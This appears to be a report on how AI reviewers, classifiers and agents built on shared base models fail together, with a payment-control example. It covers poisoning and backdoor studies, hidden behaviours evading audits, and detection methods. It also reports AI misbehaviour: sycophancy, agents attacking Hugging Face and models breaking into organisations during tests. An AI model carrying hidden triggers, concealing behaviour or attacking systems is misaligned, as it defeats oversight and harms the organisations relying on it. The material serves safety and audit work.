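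Yang ran one test on cases from outside the project, giving the rules and the three Claude judges 558 risky command-line scripts that another team had collected. The rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, and pairings of the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49. On Yang's own cases, those pairings had scored between 0.86 and 1.10. The rules again complemented a judge better than another judge did, but by a much smaller margin. For a cautious reader, this result deserves more weight than its place near the end of the paper suggests.

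The close match between 1.3% and 1.4% also depends on only seven actions. Yang tried to show that the rules and the judges err independently, using a test with limits set in advance. The test allowed a miss by one control to change the odds of a miss by the other by at most a factor of two. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed, but for three of them, 560 cases were too few to pass even if the misses had been unrelated. All four passed an easier test that only required φ to be below 0.30, but Yang rejected that test because two judges whose misses were plainly connected also passed it. The data are consistent with either independence or a moderate dependence that the study was too small to detect.

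The study also doesn't settle why the judges fail together. Yang estimates that difficult cases account for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other controls are used to score the difficulty and how "review" is counted. The same problem made Zinner's adjustment hard to interpret, and Yang doesn't treat the remainder as proof of a shared cause.

All these figures come from prewritten test cases of ordinary bad actions. Nobody was searching this particular stack for gaps, so an auditor can't use the figures to estimate how well it would stop someone who was.

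### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 bad actions. Sonnet did so on 12, Haiku on 17, Opus on 2 and the rule layer on 3. If a "review" answer counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of bad actions and was easily the best judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, which is only slightly better than Opus's 10.9%.

Yang says this choice reverses five conclusions, though in some of them the effect only shrinks. In all five, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. Its errors appeared much less correlated with those of the Claude judges, which suggested that a second vendor added protection, but about half of that apparent advantage disappeared when referrals were left out. As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three had missed, but it had blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight.

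Whether referrals count as catches can change what a company buys. In the earlier table, all four judges let through five bad actions if referrals count and 19 if they don't, while the rules and Opus let through seven either way.

The right count depends on what happens after the referral, and Yang had no data on that. In the payment example, suppose control (c) refers a suspicious draft to the member of staff in control (e). The referral may well be a catch if that person opens the original invoice, but if they read the assistant's summary instead and approve the payment, the money goes out even though control (c) flagged the problem. McDonnell and colleagues' figure of 1.70% also treats referrals as catches, since it assumes that analysts correct every record that reaches them.

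### Which model gave the verdict

Yang sent the cases to Opus in 112 batches and requested version 5 each time, but version 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 12 of those, the switch followed a refusal by version 5, and in two others the transcript showed a change of version. In the remaining 36, the only sign of the switch was a field in the technical record that identifies the model that produced the answer. Yang had chosen to log that field for every call. The older verdicts from GPT-5.5 have no such record, so nobody can tell whether the same thing happened there.

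The switches weren't spread evenly across the sets. Version 4.8 judged 79% of the bad actions in the third set and 32% of those in the first, so comparing Opus's results on the two sets would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to discard batches from the less common version, expecting few of them, but this would have removed half of the bad actions. Yang instead reported results for the full set and for each version separately.

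If a company chose its reviewer because it runs on a different model from its assistant, a silent switch can remove that difference. Had the assistant been running on Opus 4.8 and the reviewer on Opus 5, a switch like this one would have put both on the same weights for nearly half of the batches, and the inventory of controls would still have listed two models.

Individual miss rates also varied widely between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 bad actions and raised false alarms on four harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and six false alarms, so the way the cases were presented may matter as much as the version. Judging cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten changed about one verdict in ten.

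The overlap between controls was much steadier. In the repeat, with the version fixed and checked on every call, pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers on the stricter count, compared with 1.22 to 1.44 in the original run. Pairings of the rules with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18 layers, compared with 1.86 to 2.09 originally.

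## Experiments that plant a fault in the model

Yang and Kohli studied mistakes that nobody had planted, so they could only estimate how many came from a shared cause and how many from difficult cases. Researchers who plant a fault know what it is, which models have it and when it should appear. Security researchers call a planted fault a backdoor if it has a trigger, and call a model poisoned if the fault came from its training data.

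In the payment example, control (a) shares any such fault with the assistant. The further training that produced control (b), the classifier, might have removed the fault, weakened it or left it intact.

### Whether the fault survives later training

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in earlier work that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the project.

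Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create the fault at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' data. A developer therefore can't count on a large training set to dilute a planted fault. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

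The planted behaviour was narrow. When the trigger was present, the models produced meaningless text or, in a second set of experiments, switched from English to German. If a reviewer returned nonsense instead of a verdict, it would look like an outage, so this fault would be easier to notice than the silent ones that worry auditors most.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a fault would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When they continued training some of the language-switching models on clean text, the fault slowly weakened, at a pace that varied between the three versions they tried.

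In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault, a specific unauthorised action, in three models during pre-training. They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages, first with example answers, then with human preferences, and finally with rewards for completing tasks. The resulting agents operate a computer through typed commands.

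The researchers used two triggers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent took the unauthorised action at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and trigger A, the figure was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 91.3% after the second, so the later stages made almost no difference. Before the first stage, the fault rarely appeared, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. An auditor who tested only the base model could therefore have missed the fault.

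Ordinary tests wouldn't have exposed the fault either. Without the trigger, the compromised agents never took the unauthorised action on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they took it in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts that closely resembled the triggered ones. They also scored within a percentage point of clean models on general ability tests.

Together, the two studies do not yet show that 250 documents can reliably compromise a finished agent. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues planted roughly 240 times as much text as those 250 documents contained. The largest model still showed the fault at a two-hundredth of that amount, but the fault was weaker when less text was planted. The increase with model size is worrying, although it is based on only three sizes, all far smaller than current leading models.

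Many companies start from a model that somebody else has trained. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether such a company could remove a fault by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the fault still appeared in more than 90% of triggered customer-service tasks and all triggered web-browsing tasks. Performance on normal tasks improved at first, so the company would have had good reason to think the fine-tuning had worked.

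These cases were severe, because planted examples had made up a quarter to a half of the data that compromised the models. A weaker fault might have faded sooner. But the clean web data came from the same source as the data that had carried the fault, so the fine-tuning should have had a good chance of overwriting the fault.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a model whose training data contained a much smaller share of planted examples, 5%. Its success rate on normal tasks rose from 35% to about 45%, but the trigger still produced the fault more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on completing tasks in which the trigger never occurred, so the training never penalized the fault. For the same reason, rewarding a payment reviewer for correct verdicts on ordinary invoices would not remove a planted fault.

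These results count against control (b), but not conclusively, because the compromised models were still working as agents. A classifier only returns a label, so a fault planted to make an agent take unauthorised actions may have no effect on it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted faults directly in six models that sorted messages into safe and unsafe. With the trigger present, five of the models labelled between 70% and 100% of harmful messages as safe, and the sixth labelled 15% as safe. The experiment shows that a classifier can carry this kind of fault, but not that it would inherit one from a compromised base model.

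### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fault can also enter a model after pre-training, for instance when a developer fine-tunes the assistant. The base model is then free of the fault, and a separate classifier built from the same base model should be too. But the classifier may pick up the fault if the developer trains it on text that the compromised assistant wrote, even if the developer checks every line.

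The evidence for this comes from subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to favour a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

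Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanist* that a harmful trait can also pass from teacher to student, based on an experiment that their AI research system designed and ran. The system fine-tuned a teacher model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that another model judged to be safe, and trained a student from the same base model on those answers. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's safe answers.

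The answers were about laboratory safety, though, and only one model filtered them, so some may still have contained bad advice. If they did, the student learned it directly from the text. Random numbers are a cleaner test because they can't contain advice.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the whole effect comes from one method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and common way to adapt a model. It leaves each original table of weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, $B$ and $A$:

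$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α is a scaling factor the developer chooses, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and weakened again at high ones. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights.

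It also depended on the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when this instruction identified it as ChatGPT, as it had during training, but in 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen.

Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is fragile, which is fair if the question is whether someone could rely on it to pass on a trait. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because a trait that appears almost always under one standing instruction and almost never under another behaves much like a planted fault with a trigger. An auditor who tests a reviewer under a different instruction from the one the company uses could easily miss the trait.

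Two later studies found the effect again. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight of its new training tasks and proposes a way to detect and block the transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found similar patterns of transfer in five models from different families, including Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had seen no effect. The results may differ because Zhao and Zhong measured small changes in the probability of an answer, while Nief's team counted the answers the model gave.

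Zhao and Zhong also found that a student often picks up a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 comparisons. A test for the teacher's exact fault could therefore miss a related fault that the student had acquired.

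Neither study resolves the main objection, because both used LoRA, with teachers and students from the same base model. The earlier results with OpenAI's models don't resolve it either, since the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Calling the effect an artifact still suggests more safety than the evidence supports. Even if it occurs only with LoRA, it would occur often, because a company that wants a cheap classifier is quite likely to use LoRA. It remains unproven that a serious fault in a payment assistant, rather than a preference for certain animals or colours, would pass to a reviewer in this way.

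### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

If later training can't be trusted to remove a fault, an auditor might try to find it by examining the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers would be scored, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective without being told what to look for.

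That result is encouraging for one model, but the teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and it provides little evidence about other kinds of fault. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sending the models questions and reading the answers wasn't enough to identify them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or inventing citations. Further training made the models much less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.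 The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool had another model write many varied prompts for the model under test, and it raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did worse, and one cut the rate to 22.3% because the investigator pursued faults that weren't there.

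Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a fault got into a model can't tell which success rate to expect.

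Some behaviours were easy to find because they showed up in ordinary replies. One was much harder to find because it appeared only with certain users. The models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through conversation alone. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the exchange, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, because the invented users kept mentioning Anthropic.

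A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tools to matter less as investigators improve. But the models in their study may also be unusually easy to investigate. Each behaviour came from short, narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave clearer traces than gradual development over the whole of training.

The investigator had to guess what was wrong from a very large range of possibilities. An auditor of payment controls has an easier task in one respect, because they already know the outcome they are checking for. They are looking for anything that makes the reviewer approve a payment it should hold.

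### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen for an auditor in that position. It contains about 800 poisoned models, made from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison, and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

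The simplest method worked best. It adds each of about 24,000 short pieces of text to a set of test prompts and ranks the pieces by how often they bring out the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test cases and was among the top three in 17. Three other search methods, all more elaborate, never found it.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows that the method can often pick out a trigger from a list that includes it. A real auditor would first have to get the trigger onto the list, which is hard if it is a long phrase, a style of writing or a kind of situation. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would be situations.

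False alarms were the other problem. On one model, the typical random piece of text brought out the bad behaviour in 53% of prompts. On one of the safety classifiers, 97% of the random candidates turned an "unsafe" verdict into "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. The test is useful even when it can't show that someone planted a fault, because a company shouldn't use a classifier if random text can change its verdict to "safe", whatever the cause.

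To separate triggers from other disruptive text, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They calculated a quantity, σ₁, that measures how strongly the input is coupled to the weights behind a safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. For each candidate *c* they took the ratio

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and the ratio is low. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the real ones. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 when reporting the results, so an auditor would have to choose a value and check it on other models.

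They also suggest that ordinary benchmarks can reveal a fault. Scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10% in some poisoned models, while other scores hardly changed. But they measured the shift against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which their auditor doesn't have.

Other detectors look for signs of a planted fault in training examples or in the tasks a model receives. The first three rows of the next table come from Boisvert and colleagues, who tested each detector on customer-service and web-browsing tasks. The last row comes from *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

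| Detector | What it examines | Share of planted cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | Training examples | 3.2–4.3% | 0.6–6.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Training examples | 7.5–7.8% | 9.3–51.8% |
| Watch the Weights | Tasks during use | 100% | 97–100% |
| UNMASK | Inputs during use | 99.3% | 5% |

The first two are general-purpose safety classifiers that were not designed to find poisoned training data. AprielGuard did far better in a second test on web data, where the planted examples contained openly suspicious instructions. It caught 69.3% of them with no false alarms.

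Watch the Weights compares the fine-tuned model with its base and flags tasks that make unusual use of whatever changed. It flagged every triggered task but also nearly every normal one, so an alarm was almost no help in telling them apart. Boisvert and colleagues had set up the detector with examples of normal work that differed too much from the test tasks, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal by comparison. A company would have the same problem if it set up the detector with old invoices and then changed suppliers.

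UNMASK has by far the best figures, but it works only on masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanked-out words, while most language models in use write one word after another. Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of extra work when triggers are rare. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and one contains a trigger, staff would have to check about 500 harmless payments to find it.

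Searching for the trigger can still be worthwhile because a known trigger makes repair possible. In the diffusion models, further training that used the identified trigger cut the fault's success rate from 95% to 1% with little loss of normal performance. Repair without the trigger is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models, one type of fault fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Heavy deletion made another type of fault more frequent.

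### A fault in the whole control stack

These experiments each test one compromised model at a time, so they don't measure the joint miss rate of an assistant, a reviewer and a classifier built from the same compromised base.

In the closest test, Boisvert and colleagues ran compromised agents behind a separate guardrail, a control that inspects what the agent reads and does. They tried Meta's LlamaFirewall and IBM's Granite Guardian. On customer-service tasks, the agent carried out the planted action every time, with either guardrail or with none. On web tasks, it did so 91.7% of the time without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian.

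Neither guardrail had been through the training that compromised the agent, yet they stopped almost nothing. The harmful action used a tool the agent was allowed to use and was harmful only in context. A guardrail without the planted fault therefore gives no protection against it if the guardrail can't recognise the resulting action as wrong. The test also can't show how much protection a company would lose if the guardrail shared the agent's fault, because there was hardly any to lose. Measuring that would require a control that catches most bad actions when its own model is sound.

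The published rates for single models aren't enough to work out how often two copies would show a fault together. Hu and colleagues found that their largest agent showed the fault at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. If a second copy reviewed the first and showed the fault just as often, both could show it together on anywhere from about 0.6% to 92.7% of prompts. The low figure applies if every prompt is equally likely to bring out the fault, because the chance on a single attempt is then about 8%, and the chance that both copies show it is 0.08², or about 0.6%. The high figure applies if the fault appears every time on some prompts and never on others.

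Whether both copies fail also depends on what the second one reads. Suppose the trigger is in the supplier's invoice. If control (a) receives only the drafted payment, the trigger may never reach it, and it could check the draft normally. But it couldn't detect an account number that differs from the one on the invoice. Giving it the invoice makes it a better check on ordinary mistakes, but also exposes it to the same trigger as the assistant.

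## What incidents, surveys and audit rules show

Laboratory tests haven't yet measured how a whole control stack behaves when its base model fails. Incident records from companies that run such stacks every day should help, but few are public, and those mostly describe related failures rather than this one.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

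The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
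| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Monitoring and user feedback after release | The problem was clear within about two days |

OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

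The user trial was a poor check on this change because the new reward trained the model to please users, and the trial measured whether users were pleased. The fault probably improved the result. A company would make the same mistake if it trained a payment reviewer to agree with past approvals and then judged the reviewer by how often staff accepted its verdicts.

GPT-4o's sycophancy passed several different kinds of checks before launch. The control that caught it worked only after the public had the model, much as control (f) in the payment example works only after the money has gone. This wasn't a case of one base model disabling its own reviewers. In its account, OpenAI doesn't blame the release on model-based controls that had inherited the sycophancy, and some of the human testers did notice something.

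### Many copies, and one wrong setting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, the company behind one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

That number should concern anyone planning to have one copy of a model supervise another. But it doesn't measure error correlation, because the agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some may have joined because others did. Reid and colleagues would call that conformity, which needs a different remedy from a fault that each copy has from the start. About 500 agents did not take part, so sharing a model and a channel did not make every copy act alike.

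Failures can share a cause outside the models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Models from one developer have much in common, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the misconfiguration, but replacing one model with another would not have corrected the configuration. Likewise, payment software that releases a draft when a reviewer is too slow will do so whichever vendor supplied the reviewer.

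### Commercial systems that failed the same people

The broadest evidence from commercial products is older. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a follow-up to *Picking on the Same Person*. Rishi Bommasani led the team, and Connor Toups was the paper's lead author. The team used records of nine commercial systems from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Three analysed text, three images and three speech. The records, from 2020 to 2022, covered 11 datasets with 1.7 million data points in total.

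Toups and colleagues counted how often all the systems in a group were right or all were wrong, and compared this with the frequency expected from each system's error rate. Unanimous results were more common than expected in every group. Some people got a wrong result from every available system, so changing supplier would not have helped them.

The team also followed the systems as their developers updated them. When one became more accurate, the systems as a group improved less than expected, because the update mostly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly. Similarly, a company that upgrades its reviewer might lower that reviewer's miss rate but hardly change the number of bad payments that get past the whole stack.

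In a separate test, the team compared three models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models were unanimously right or unanimously wrong more often than expected on images of darker skin, and slightly less often than expected on lighter skin. The dermatologists' verdicts showed no such difference. Two dermatologists are too few to support strong conclusions about doctors in general, but the result is consistent with people and models finding different cases hard, a difference that makes a human check valuable.

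The suppliers had not disclosed what data or models their products were built on, so Toups and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shared errors came from a common origin or from images and recordings that would be difficult for any system. The products also predate today's language models, and none was meant to check another. The team didn't know who used the products or where, so it couldn't trace the shared errors to any particular loss.

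### Why a complete failure might leave no record

No public case appears to have established that a fault in one base model defeated a whole control stack. To prove this, an investigator would have to show that the worker and its checkers depended on the same model, that the fault led each of them to the wrong verdict, and that the remaining controls also let the action through.

Ordinary business records rarely contain that much. Suppose the payment assistant drafts a payment to a thief, controls (a), (b) and (c) pass it, and the member of staff in control (e) approves it. The file then contains three passes and an employee's signature, so the company will probably record the loss as supplier fraud or the employee's mistake. Unless somebody kept the exact input to each control and the version of the model that answered, nobody can check later for a common cause. In one experiment, Yang noticed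 most of the model switches only because of a field that many companies have no reason to save.

A pattern may be visible only to someone who can see several companies' records, because each company sees just a handful of odd losses and has an explanation for each. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that members contrasted an outage, which can spread trouble within minutes, with correlated errors that build up gradually across firms and "may only become apparent through cross-firm comparison". The Consortium is a forum of financial firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in 2025, and its minutes give members' opinions, not official policy.

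Some members wanted more standard reporting of AI incidents for this reason. One of the Consortium's working groups also proposed four steps for handling a failure: identify its type, detect it from observable signals, identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance. The payment company in this example had skipped the third step.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge* in November 2026. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), they think there may never be a single failure that makes the connection between the affected organisations obvious. Instead, patterns might emerge from claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits at otherwise unrelated organisations.

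cash.ch's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen laut Allianz rasant* reports that Allianz Commercial, another insurer, believes the known cases of loss from AI are only a small part of the total. It cites an MIT count of 453 cases of harm from AI in 2025, 50% more than the year before. That count includes every kind of harm, so it doesn't show how many cases shared a cause. Insurers also have a reason to describe the risks they cover as large and hidden.

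A more reassuring explanation for the empty record is that few companies have given AI systems enough authority for such a failure to happen. In the latest survey of UK financial firms, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% were using agents, or planning to use them, for actions such as starting payments or trades. Most agents recommend an action and a person carries it out. This limits the damage if the person reads the original documents, but much less so if they read a summary from the same model.

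The lack of public cases is weak evidence in either direction, because exposure has been low and the records that would reveal a failure mostly don't exist.

### How concentrated the supply of models is

The Bank of England and the FCA survey UK financial firms about AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms. The survey asked them to name their top three outside suppliers of models, and three companies accounted for 44% of the mentions, up from 18% in 2022. A firm that ran one model from a supplier would have counted the same as a firm that ran fifty, so the figure is not the share of models that the three companies supply, though people sometimes quote it that way.

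The fourth edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a client summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the three largest suppliers of model APIs accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. An API is a connection through which a company's software calls a model on the supplier's computers. For cloud and computing services, the top three accounted for 79%. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

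The figures 18, 44 and 54 don't form a reliable trend. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. Its survey had 196 respondents, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered it in full.

Another pair of figures is a better indicator of exposure to shared base models. In 2024, foundation models made up 17% of reported uses of AI, and the most common type of model was gradient boosting, an older method that firms usually train on their own data. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The definitions and samples differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

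In the 2024 survey, third parties supplied a third of all AI uses but 64% of those in risk and compliance, the department that runs many of a firm's controls. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had made it. These firms would struggle to find out which model an AI reviewer was built on.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* also found that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. In its survey, 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. The first two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of firms must use both OpenAI and Google, although the survey doesn't show whether they use one to check the other.

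Large banks have also started to spread their business across more AI providers. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* reports figures from Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking. OpenAI's models had powered roughly half of the AI uses that the largest banks disclosed, but that share fell to about a third by the end of 2025. Much of the business went to Anthropic and Google.

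These surveys describe the market, but an auditor needs to know about one control stack. Suppose a company chose the suppliers of its assistant and its reviewer separately and at random, in proportion to the relationships in the 2026 survey. It would choose the same one of the three leaders for both between 10% and 29% of the time, depending on how the 54% is divided among them. The real figure could be much higher, because a company that already has a contract, security approval and staff who know the product will be inclined to use the same supplier for everything.

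### Different suppliers with the same weakness

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), one working group warned in October 2025 that widespread use of the same or similar models, "even across different vendors", could produce correlated errors and spread flaws quickly between institutions. The group gave the example of programming. If many firms write software with the help of the same models, their programs will become very similar. A bank might then replace a faulty program with another firm's product and find that it has the same bug. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem among their students.

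Model updates are another shared cause of failure. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that suppliers change their models at short notice and customers have little say. Another group added that failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ, because systems act quickly, with little supervision, and depend on the same services.

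Zurich and St. Gallen draw the same distinction in different words, calling it concentration when many organisations rely on one supplier and correlation when separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, designs or ways of making decisions. They conclude that buying from several suppliers can create a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*.

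The report's evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with executives at Zurich, which commissioned the study. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what an insurer worries about, but they can't establish how often different systems fail together. Kim's and Goel's comparisons of models are far stronger evidence on that question. The report matters more as a sign that insurers may begin to ask customers about the lineage of their models, since one shared failure could bring claims from many firms that an insurer had covered as separate risks.

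The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that if finance and other critical sectors depend on a few general-purpose systems, one flaw could cause failures in many organisations at once. Such warnings are plausible, and the theory supports them, but they are still expert forecasts. None includes a joint miss rate measured in a working system.

### What current rules ask for

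A rule might require a company to validate each model, to know its suppliers, or to test what happens when one model causes several controls to fail. The next table sorts the main rules by these requirements.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Validation of each model | Attention to suppliers | Required test of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK model-risk principles (SS1/23) | Banks that use their own models to set capital | Yes | Yes, for outside models | No |
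| US model-risk guidance (SR 11-7, 2011 text) | Banks | Yes | Yes, for outside models | No, but it names the risk |
| FCA good practice (2026) | UK financial firms | Yes, including stress tests | Yes, including reliance on one model | No set test |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly developers of listed systems | Yes | Yes | No |
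| California AB 1405, as introduced | People who audit AI | No | No | No |

### Bank model-risk guidance

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published the UK principles in 2023. A bank has to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have someone independent of the developers validate them. The inventory should also help the bank see how its models depend on one another, which gives an auditor a good place to start. But a bank can record a dependency without testing what happens when the shared part fails.

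Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, defended this approach in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the principles apply to any technology and deliberately cover factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them during 2026.

At Bank of England meetings in late 2025, several firms that have to apply the principles said their usual way of validating a model would stop working as generative AI and agents spread. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which nobody can fully do for a large language model. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records their suggestion that banks instead put more effort into testing and monitoring what whole AI systems do.

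In June 2026, the AI Consortium's members went further and proposed testing both the complete system and each component, since a supplier can update one model without changing the others. A test of the complete system would reveal ordinary cases where components miss the same problem, which separate validations can't reveal. It still wouldn't show what protection remains after the base model fails, because the model is working normally during the test.

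American regulators described this risk long before language models. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to consider the risk from their models in aggregate as well as one by one. It listed common assumptions, data and methods as sources of aggregate risk, along with any other factors that "could adversely affect several models and their outputs at the same time". A base model shared by three AI reviewers fits that description. But the guidance let each bank decide how to assess aggregate risk, and most of its detail is about validating individual models.

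If a bank follows SR 11-7 and runs three AI reviewers on the same base model, an auditor can ask for its assessment of their aggregate risk, which three separate validation reports would not provide.

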